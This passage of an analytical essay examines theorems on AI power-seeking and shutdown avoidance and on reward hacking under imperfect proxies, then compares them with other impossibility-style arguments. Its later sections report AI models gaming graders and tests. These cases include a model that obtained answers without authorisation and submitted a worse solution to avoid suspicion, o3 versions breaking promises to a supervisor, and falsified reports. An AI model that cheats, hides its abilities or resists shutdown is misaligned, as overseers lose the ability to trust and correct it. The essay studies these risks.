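The theorems are about a *Markov decision process*, a simplified world with a finite list of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function R gives every state a score. An agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on receives a total of

R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …,

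where the *discount rate* γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is ½, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth as much as an immediate one. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total from any state.

When γ is 1, the total reward can grow without limit, so Turner and colleagues compare the average reward per step instead. Then only the states the agent ends up in matter, because a state it passes through once has no effect on a long-run average.

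They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of (V*(s) − R(s)).

V*(s) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy receives starting from s, and the average is over reward functions drawn from some distribution. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result bounded as γ approaches 1.

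Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of ½, the average reward there. A room from which the agent can move to any of three permanent end states has a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

These figures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in it rewards only being switched off, the shutdown state has more power than any other. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a way to say, without assuming a particular distribution, that the room is usually better.

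### Eighteen permutations out of 24

Suppose a robot can either switch itself off or enter a room with three exits. Wherever it ends up, it stays for good. The four end states have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. A robot that maximises its average reward goes to the end state with reward 4. That is shutdown in six of the 24 possible orders and one of the room's exits in the other 18, so not switching off is optimal in three quarters of the orders.

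The general proof works by exchanging rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best end state, exchanging shutdown's reward with A's gives a permutation of that function that makes the room best. Different reward functions remain different after the exchange, so at least as many permutations make the room best as make shutdown best. In the example, the exchange also works with B and with C, so three times as many permutations make the room best.

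Turner and colleagues say that something holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations strictly favour one option as strictly favour the other. They apply this to Pac-Man, keeping its rules but not its score. If a ghost catches the player, the player is stuck in a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other end states. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, although few of them resemble the game's real score.

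This sense of "most" is weaker than the everyday one, because ties count for neither side. Suppose three of the robot's four end states have a reward of 1 and the fourth has a reward of 0. Of the four ways to arrange these rewards, one puts the 0 on shutdown and gives the robot a reason to avoid it. In the other three, shutdown is as good as the best end state in the room. The theorem still holds, because one arrangement favors avoiding shutdown and none favors shutdown.

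The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. A robot with a γ of 0 maximizes only the reward of the next state, so it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing inside the room's entrance. If those rewards differ, each is higher in half of the permutations, so avoiding shutdown is no longer optimal in most of them.

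The more powerful option is not always the optimal one. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a power of ¾ and another to a power of ⅔. The first action is optimal for only a third of random reward functions because it is usually a detour.

### The premise about real systems

Turner and colleagues acknowledged the gap between their theorems and real AI, writing that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". Real agents seldom see the whole state of the world, and trained policies are rarely optimal. An optimal policy can also be very unrealistic. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win.

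Turner and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that counting permutations gives each one equal weight, although some may be more likely to occur in practice. Developers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues replied that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorem does not establish this claim about the reward functions people write.

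They went further in discussing a hypothetical real-world agent, writing that it would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could. They also conjectured that optimal policies with γ close to 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They did not prove this, and acknowledged that nobody yet understood formally when power-seeking policies disempower others.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

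The most detailed criticism is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which targets the argument that AI agents will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. This argument requires not only that power would help with many goals, but also that agents are likely to pursue it, and to pursue it so far that success would be a catastrophe. Money, for example, would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of punishment, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

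Thorstad's first objection is that Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but the argument needs one about taking over. Resistance to shutdown helps explain why people could not stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. Power in the formal sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more of it.

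This is right about what the theorem proves, but resistance to shutdown would be serious even in an agent with no interest in ruling anyone. Developers expect to make mistakes and to correct them by switching a system off and retraining it. If an agent with a slightly wrong goal prevented this, it could keep doing damage for a long time. The theorem would support that more modest worry if its premise about goals held.

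### A closed region for counting sheep

Thorstad's second objection is that the count is too easy to reverse. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state there is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three end states. Each of the 12 states has a different reward, and the agent goes to the one with the highest reward and stays there. That state is in Dreamland in three quarters of the permutations. The same counting argument that showed that most goals favour avoiding shutdown therefore also shows, by the same margin, that most goals favour staying in Dreamland forever. It is easy to add more states to Dreamland, since a counter with 100 binary digits has over 10³⁰ of them.

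A defender of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then developers could remove the danger by giving every agent a large enough Dreamland, and the theorem would be a poor basis for predicting catastrophe. The defender could instead say that a sensible agent would see that the nine states are practically the same and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting. If nine similar states should not count nine times, anyone using the method has to say which differences between states matter to the agent, and that requires knowing something about its goals.

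The theorem still holds, because it correctly describes what is optimal in Dreamland too. But what counts as "most reward functions" depends partly on how someone divides the world into states.

### Permuted goals and trained goals

Thorstad's last objection addresses the premise most directly. An agent acts on the goal it has, not on permutations of that goal, so counting the permutations is relevant only if the agent could easily have had one of them as its goal instead.

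Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who needs to cross the road. One can help, rob, blackmail or murder her, and Thorstad values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. A crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 permutations of these values, the same count as for the robot. Nobody would infer that a person has a three-in-four chance of growing up to be a criminal, or that decent people are lucky. Upbringing does not shuffle values among outcomes, and adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making anybody more dangerous.

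Training does not shuffle values either. If it were equally likely to produce each of the robot's 24 possible goals, the probability of a goal that favours the room would be three quarters, because 18 of the goals do. But the theorem does not restrict how likely each goal is, so that probability can be anything from zero to one. If developers reward the robot for switching off on request, most of the probability may fall on the six goals that favour shutdown.

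This argument does not show that trained agents are safe. If developers reward a robot only for finishing tasks, and being switched off always interrupts a task, training might produce goals that favour the room far more often than three times in four. The count therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the danger any more than it sets a lower one.

Thorstad is more optimistic, because language models have absorbed much of human moral understanding. When asked how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the right answer, which is evidence against stories in which a machine follows an instruction far too literally. It is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do after long training to complete difficult tasks.

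### Agents that are not optimal

In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli removed the assumption of optimality. Their paper *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* covers any procedure whose choices depend on an adjustable parameter, such as a reward function. A procedure is *retargetable* if permuting the parameter can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to a larger set.

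For example, suppose the robot sometimes makes mistakes, and chooses each end state with a probability that increases with its reward. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A also swaps their probabilities. If the robot was more likely to switch off than to enter the room, it is now more likely to enter the room. The earlier proof therefore still works, although the robot is not optimal. It would not work for a robot with a switch that turns it off regardless of its rewards, because permuting the rewards does not change what that robot does.

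This result is more general, so the original theorem can't be dismissed only because trained systems are imperfect. But the conclusion is still about most permutations of the parameter. The old lady's helper is retargetable too, since different values would lead to different actions. Retargetability shows that a procedure could have served other goals, but it doesn't establish how often training will make it do so.

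### Goals that fit the training

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the mathematics to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assume that an agent learns a random goal from the set of goals consistent with the rewards it received in training. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutting down when it has to choose whether to do so in a new situation.

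The robot example gives a rough idea of how training can change the count. If training has not involved any of the four end states, all 24 orders remain possible and 18 favour the room. If training rules out every goal that ranks A above shutdown, 12 orders remain and shutdown is best in six of them, so the room no longer has a majority. If training also rules out every goal that ranks B above shutdown, eight orders remain and shutdown is still best in six. Three quarters of the goals that fit the training then favour shutdown, even though the robot has learned nothing about C.

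This kind of count is much more informative than one over all permutations, because it uses evidence about the system. It points to a real danger where training does not settle the value of shutdown. But it still treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely. Learning methods have an inductive bias towards some of the solutions that fit their data, and may favour some goals in the same way.

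### A wider range of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a more general version of the claim. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent collects rewards from states along the way, whereas Tarsney assumes only that the agent maximises expected utility over final outcomes and makes its choices in a finite decision tree. Each strategy gives a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome, and an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

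Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, exclude no range of utilities, and almost never produce an agent that values every outcome equally. The results depend on how one range of lotteries exceeds another.

- If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose it than not.
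- If the larger range extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, a random agent is almost certain to choose it.
- If the larger range contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, with some outcomes exchanged for others, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

In a simple case of the first result, an agent chooses between getting outcome X for certain and being free to pick either X or Y. Half the time it prefers Y, so it keeps its freedom. When it prefers X, it can get X either way, so it tosses a coin. It therefore keeps its freedom three times in four.

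The result about ranges that extend in every direction is the most interesting, because it does not rely on counting goals. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely if an agent switches off, but if it stays on, it can move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent between all three, it would prefer making at least one of these moves to switching off. This holds even if its goals were carefully trained, so Thorstad's objection to permuted goals does not apply. Tarsney adds that such an agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome in exchange for the more powerful position.

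The premise about the agent's options needs defending. Tarsney argues that survival often gives an agent a larger range of lotteries, since a surviving agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have followed its destruction. But an outcome can include how it came about. An agent may distinguish "the developers asked me to stop and I did" from "the developers asked me to stop and I refused". Once it has refused, it can no longer bring about the first of these, so refusing gives it a different range rather than a larger one. Similarly, robbing the bank makes Thorstad richer but rules out every outcome in which Thorstad is honest.

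Tarsney accepts that these orderings will rarely apply exactly, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities, but describes them as useful idealisations, like infinitely repeated games in game theory. Tarsney also proves that no such notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face without information about its goals. Instrumental convergence is more predictive, Tarsney argues, when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since it could then bring about almost any outcome it wanted.

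*Instrumental Divergence* (J. Dmitri Gallow, 2024) also studies rational agents with randomly selected desires, but reaches a weaker conclusion. Gallow finds that these agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires, and give them more choices later. He does not find a similar tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the three tendencies support the prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also points out that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

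Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than their titles suggest. Tarsney quotes Gallow's warning that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology, and replies that an elementary result can still be informative. Both find some tendency for agents to keep their options open, but neither concludes from this that catastrophe will follow. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument for catastrophic risk deserves, partly because it is unclear how hard it will be to train unwanted tendencies out of an agent.

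### Which traits training selects

Turner has since expressed reservations, on his own website, about using optimal policies to think about trained agents. In the essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to it, and does not necessarily become the agent's goal. If so, asking what would maximise a reward function is the wrong way to predict what training on that function will produce.

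The missing premise would have to come from a theory of which traits training makes more common. The *Price equation* from evolutionary biology is a suitable tool, since it relates the change in a trait to the trait's covariance with reproductive success. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's attempts at a task have some trait, and that these score 0.7 on average while the others score 0.5. If every attempt left copies in proportion to its score, the trait's share would rise to 0.14/0.54, or about 26 per cent. It would rise even if the trait merely accompanied something else that raised the score.

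*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this to reinforcement learning. Its first experiment rewards only the quality of an action. An unrewarded trait becomes more common when it tends to accompany good actions and rarer when it tends to accompany bad ones, and the Price equation closely tracks both changes. A trait that never appears in any attempt cannot spread, however well it would have scored. The permutation count, by contrast, gives full weight to goals that no model has shown any sign of having.

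A behaviour's starting frequency matters for the same reason. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula in which the boost a behaviour receives from a batch of training is proportional to its share of the attempts multiplied by its average advantage in score. With the same advantage, a behaviour found in 50% of attempts gets 50 times the boost of one found in 1%. Beam's developers predicted changes in behaviour more accurately from frequency and advantage together than from frequency alone.

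A more ambitious attempt is Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, is meant to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on a range of training pipelines and models.

The forum post *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of how *reward-seeking* emerges. A reward-seeking AI model tries to work out what its grader wants and to provide it. The post hypothesizes that more varied training makes this more likely. In the toy model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. The variety required grows as a power of the initial rarity. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, the toy model links a tendency to facts about training that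 people can measure and change.

The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research and OpenAI tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or another authority wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same test on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The model and its training evidently matter, which is a reason to measure these tendencies rather than infer them from a count of possible goals.

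Seeking reward is also not the same as avoiding shutdown. A framework that tracks traits during training covers only the situations that training includes, and agents may behave differently elsewhere. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places full of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. It had learned to value something that reliably went with reward in training, not a random permutation of its intended goal. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that nobody yet has a principled account of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments. To begin building one, they trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 new environments.

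## Theorems on optimising an imperfect proxy reward

Developers can rarely write down exactly what they want from an AI system, so they train it on a *proxy reward*, a score that stands in for the *true reward*, which is how good its behaviour is. *Reward hacking* is raising the proxy reward at the expense of the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a racing game in which a program learned to spin its boat in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

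Several theorems show that reward hacking is possible, and people use them to argue that training will produce it. The bridge premise in this argument has more support than the one used with the power-seeking theorems. Training searches for behaviour with a high proxy score, including behaviour that exploits a flaw in the score, whereas developers do not draw goals at random from a list of permutations.

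### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of proxy and true rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Otherwise, the pair is *unhackable*.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy gives one point per room. If the true rewards for cleaning them are 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom instead of the kitchen raises the proxy from 1 to 2 but lowers the true reward from 3 to 2.5.

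Here the robot either cleans a room or does not. A *stochastic* policy can also choose at random, for example by cleaning the attic 60 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only in the trivial cases where one of them gives every policy the same score or both rank all policies in the same order.

An example with two rooms shows why. Let x be the probability that the robot cleans the attic and y the probability that it cleans the kitchen, so that every policy is a point in a square. Suppose the true reward is x + y and the proxy is 2x + y. Policies with the same true reward lie on a straight line, as do policies with the same proxy reward. Through any point inside the square, these two lines have different slopes, so they cross there, and the policies in one wedge between them have a higher proxy reward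 and a lower true reward. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.35) raises the proxy from 1.5 to 1.55 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.95. The wedge disappears only if the lines have the same slope and both rewards increase in the same direction.

The general proof works the same way in more dimensions. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so rewards with different rankings always leave a wedge. Considering only policies that are close to optimal for the proxy does not remove the wedge, because the corner of the square where they lie still has area.

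If the set of policies is finite, two rewards can differ without any switch between policies raising one and lowering the other. For example, if the robot must either always or never clean each room, only the four corners of the square remain, and no switch between them raises 2x + y while lowering x + y. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward and any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable. The proxy a developer has chosen may still be hackable, as the robot with the valuable kitchen shows.

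It is unclear which result applies to a language model. Its output is random, but there are far more possible texts than weights, so changing the weights can produce only a thin subset of all stochastic policies. The impossibility theorem does not cover sets that thin. Skalse and colleagues give one example of a thin infinite set that allows a non-trivial unhackable pair and another that does not.

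### From a possible change to a likely one

The two-room robot also shows that hackability implies little about training. Its proxy and true rewards are a hackable pair, but a robot that fully maximises the proxy always cleans both rooms, which is also the best policy for the true reward. Even if small changes from the centre of the square are equally likely in every direction, only about one in ten of those that raise the proxy lowers the true reward. The definition of hackability does not distinguish this proxy from one for which the figure is nine in ten.

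Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts harmless cases as hackable, such as a robot that washes dishes when it could have solved climate change and scored worse on dishes. They write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". But they conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable, and so cannot be safely optimized". This follows only if optimisation will find a harmful change, a premise they do not supply.

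That premise is more plausible than the corresponding ones in earlier cases. Users may never encounter a rare input that makes a chatbot hallucinate, but once a model has exploited a flaw in its reward and scored well, training makes the exploit more common. The model still has to find the flaw first. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 in which Alexander Pan and colleagues deliberately built imperfect proxies for nine settings. Training led to reward hacking in five.

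A developer may also need to compare only a few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a proxy is unhackable relative to a set of two policies: the one that maximises the proxy and a reference policy. This guarantee is weak by Skalse and colleagues' standard, but it means that maximising the proxy will not leave the developer worse off than keeping the reference policy.

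### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a result about what optimisation will do, rather than could do. They model the world as a list of attributes that people value, and the proxy depends on only some of them.

In their example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, which represents limited user attention and page space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

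Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the feed starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, giving a true utility of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at zero. This fall is inevitable because the system can trade any remaining diversity for a little more revenue.

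The loss is small here because diversity cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem allows it to be as large as one likes, under these assumptions:

- more of any attribute is better, but increasing one uses up capacity that all of them share;
- pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable overall, for instance because each attribute has diminishing returns;
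- some attribute that the proxy omits can fall low enough;
- the proxy never changes, and the system optimises it to the limit.

Under these assumptions, the system eventually drives utility below any given level. This holds for every way of optimising the proxy, so the theorem establishes that the decline will happen, not just that it could. The bridge premise is that the real world meets the assumptions, the last of which is the most doubtful. The theorem also concerns unlimited optimisation and doesn't specify when the decline begins, so it doesn't show that a limited training run would be long enough to cause one.

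Developers also revise their proxies. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that each round of optimisation can improve matters if people can update the proxy often enough and the system does not waste resources. They also show that every gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain if the system leaves the omitted attributes unchanged. Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state, but they accept that it is hard to make a system leave a large, unknown set of attributes alone.

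*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about everything people care about, and finds conditions under which a catastrophic proxy can still exist. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small error in the reward does great harm. An agent earns a large reward M for reaching a goal, but then has to spend a long time elsewhere before it can return. The proxy wrongly adds a reward of M/20 for each step spent at a stepping stone to the goal. If a round trip takes 1,000 steps, returning to the goal earns only about M/1,000 per step, so the agent earns far more proxy reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. Both results concern what can happen, but the second shows that the size of an error in the reward is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

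### Heavy and light tails

Optimising an imperfect proxy can still increase the true reward. Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. An output whose proxy score is 4 points above average then has an expected true reward 2 points above average. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

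The result can change if the noise sometimes takes extreme values. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train a language model to score highly on it. Developers usually subtract from this score a penalty that grows with the *KL divergence* of the new model from the original. To calculate this divergence, they divide the new model's probability of producing an output by the original model's, take the logarithm, and average over the new model's outputs. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will not produce outputs that the reward model misjudges.

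Whether the penalty works depends on the *tail* of the errors, meaning how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size increases. A *light* tail falls at least as fast as some exponential curve, and a *heavy* tail falls more slowly than any. Suppose a model wants to raise its average proxy score by 10. It could produce outputs that score at least 1,000 one per cent of the time, or outputs that score at least a million 0.001 per cent of the time. The divergence this requires depends on how rare such outputs were originally:

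| Minimum score | How often | KL divergence if a score above x has probability 1/x³ (heavy tail) | KL divergence if it has probability e^(−x) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the proxy's error has a heavy tail, the model can get a given gain in proxy reward for almost no penalty by relying on rarer and more extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average proxy reward can become arbitrarily high while the model's divergence from the original model approaches zero. If the true reward has a light tail, the model then performs no better than it did before training, an outcome they call "catastrophic Goodhart" even though performance does not get worse.

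If the true reward has no upper limit, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, relaxing the penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. Whether the errors are light-tailed in practice is an empirical question, which researchers can investigate by measuring the tails of real reward models.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a version of Meta's Llama. The scores mostly looked like a bell curve, which has a light tail, although Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, and the best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts. That string was so improbable that producing it one per cent of the time would require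 a divergence of 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

This is evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, but it is not conclusive, because there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings and the search covered very few of them. A heavy tail would show only that bad policies with a high proxy reward exist. Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds such a policy depends on how the training proceeds.

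The independence assumption is a bigger weakness in the optimistic result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy's errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre outputs have any errors. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings the true reward back to its average.

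Limiting the reward to a fixed range removes heavy tails, but a model may still earn a high reward without doing the task. In much of today's training for programming, for example, a model's code either passes a set of tests or fails. A pass-or-fail score cannot have a heavy tail, but a model that can edit the tests can pass them without solving the task.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues had already measured the effect of over-optimising a proxy reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion weights as the "gold" standard instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to imitate it, and then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against these proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

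They optimised by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n sampling*, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score in best-of-n sampling follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has β log d in place of βd.

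Larger proxies trained on more data gave higher gold scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. The KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

The independent-noise model cannot produce such a fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors depended on the true quality of the answers, or that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the ones they tested. Hackability means only that a change of this kind is possible, but here training did produce one, after first improving both rewards. Developers can stop at the peak if they can measure the true reward, but they cannot identify it from the proxy alone.

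*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The paper used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality.

### Reward hacking in recent language models

Recent models hack rewards outside such artificial set-ups. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on identical tasks. R1-Zero, which had gone through more reinforcement learning, exploited weaknesses in the scoring substantially more often. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models on four games with deliberate loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit them without being instructed to. Because the loopholes were deliberate, this result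 does not show how common loopholes are.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models achieved high visible rewards in simple test environments while doing worse on hidden safety objectives, even without being trained on those environments. Reinforcement learning did not correct this.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues, collects more examples. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, recorded a higher rate of cheating for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same tools. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model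 for hacks could also make it behave badly in unrelated situations.

Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs, because ordinary tests cannot distinguish a model that acts to please the grader from one that acts to help the user. The two behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. In the honesty test, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed these preferences.

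They then gave each copy a programming task that it could not finish without a certain tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use. They did this with an early and a late version of o3.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a test of whether the model would falsify a report, the late version was again much more sensitive to the grader's preferences. In tests of programming style, the models increasingly sided with the grader, while how they resolved conflicts between users, company leaders and the law changed little. This counts against the explanation that later models simply absorb the documents better.

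The result comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The trend was clear in some tests and mixed in others, and vigji did not find it in Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models whose training by Redwood Research had led them to cheat on programming tests. In one programming-style test, cheating was associated with an increase in the grader's influence from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

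### How much of the premise the evidence supplies

These findings give reason to expect that strong optimisation will often find a flaw in a reward if one is within reach. Researchers have seen this in models from several developers, and the DeepSeek comparison and the o3 run suggest that reinforcement learning is part of the cause. The experiments support this conclusion and do not depend on Skalse and colleagues' theorem. The theorem adds a reason not to expect a slightly simplified reward to be safe under every possible change of policy.

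The evidence is weaker on how much harm to expect. A proxy counts as hackable however small the loss of true reward, and most of the examples concern programming tasks, where researchers can check whether the model solved the problem. They have much less evidence about work that is hard to check, where undetected hacking could be more common, and the published cases cannot show how common. Højmark and colleagues' experiment also measures a tendency under false beliefs, not a fall in true reward during o3's training. A model that seeks reward may behave well as long as its grader rewards the right things.

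Großmann cites Skalse and Gao to support the claim that alignment is not solvable, and correctly reports that optimising a proxy *can* reduce the true reward, but the evidence does not show that training on a proxy must fail. Gao and colleagues' models improved before they got worse, and better proxies gave better results. How far a developer can safely optimise depends on the proxy, the training method and how well someone can measure the true outcome.

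## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The eight cases include ten arguments worth comparing, because two cases pair an older argument with a recent one. The table shortens the names of the five gaps. "Arbitrary programs" also covers arbitrary goals and policies.

| Theorem | What it ranges over | Conclusion drawn | Who drew it | Gaps | What exposed or closed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
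| Limits of perceptrons | Votes over local predicates | Neural networks are a dead end | Later readers; Minsky and Papert as a conjecture | Architecture | Back-propagation |
| NP-completeness of training | Every list of examples, for one small network | Back-propagation is likely to be slow | Blum and Rivest | Worst case; architecture | Larger networks trained on real data |
| AI-by-Learning | Every distribution that a program can sample efficiently | Machine learning cannot produce human-level AI | Van Rooij and colleagues | Worst case; asymptotic | Guerzhoy's substitution of ImageNet for human behaviour |
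| Sample-size bounds | Every distribution of examples | A network needs more examples than weights | Users of a popular rule | Upper bound; worst case | Bartlett's theorem; networks that broke the rule and worked |
| Gold's theorem | Every order of presenting sentences | Children must have innate grammar | Linguists and psychologists | Worst case; asymptotic | Results on random sentences; Johnson's analysis |
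| Inevitable hallucination | A ground truth built to contradict every model | Nobody can eliminate hallucination | Xu and colleagues | Worst case; asymptotic | Proof that the errors can be rare; models that abstain |
| Undecidability of harm | Every program | Nobody can control a superintelligence | A press release and news reports | Arbitrary programs; worst case | CSER's reply; verified software |
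| NP-completeness of verification | Every network and linear specification | Nobody can verify that capable AI is safe | Yao; Agarwal | Worst case; arbitrary programs | Verifiers that settle most benchmark instances, on small networks |
| Power-seeking | Every permutation of a reward function | AI agents will seek power | Later readers; partly Turner and colleagues | Arbitrary programs; asymptotic | Thorstad's counterexamples; open for trained agents |
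| Hackable rewards | All stochastic policies | Nobody can safely optimise a learned reward | Skalse and colleagues | Arbitrary programs; worst case | Partly closed by experiments in which training found the flaw |

### A class and one of its members

Nine of the ten arguments have at least two gaps. The gaps occur together because they are versions of one mistake, applying a claim about a large class to a particular instance without showing that the instance belongs to the class or is typical of it.

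Membership fails when someone treats a multilayer network as a perceptron, or assumes that an input of ordinary size is large enough for an asymptotic result to apply. Typicality fails when someone treats an AI product like a program written to defeat its checker, or photographs like a distribution that a theorist built to require as many examples as possible.

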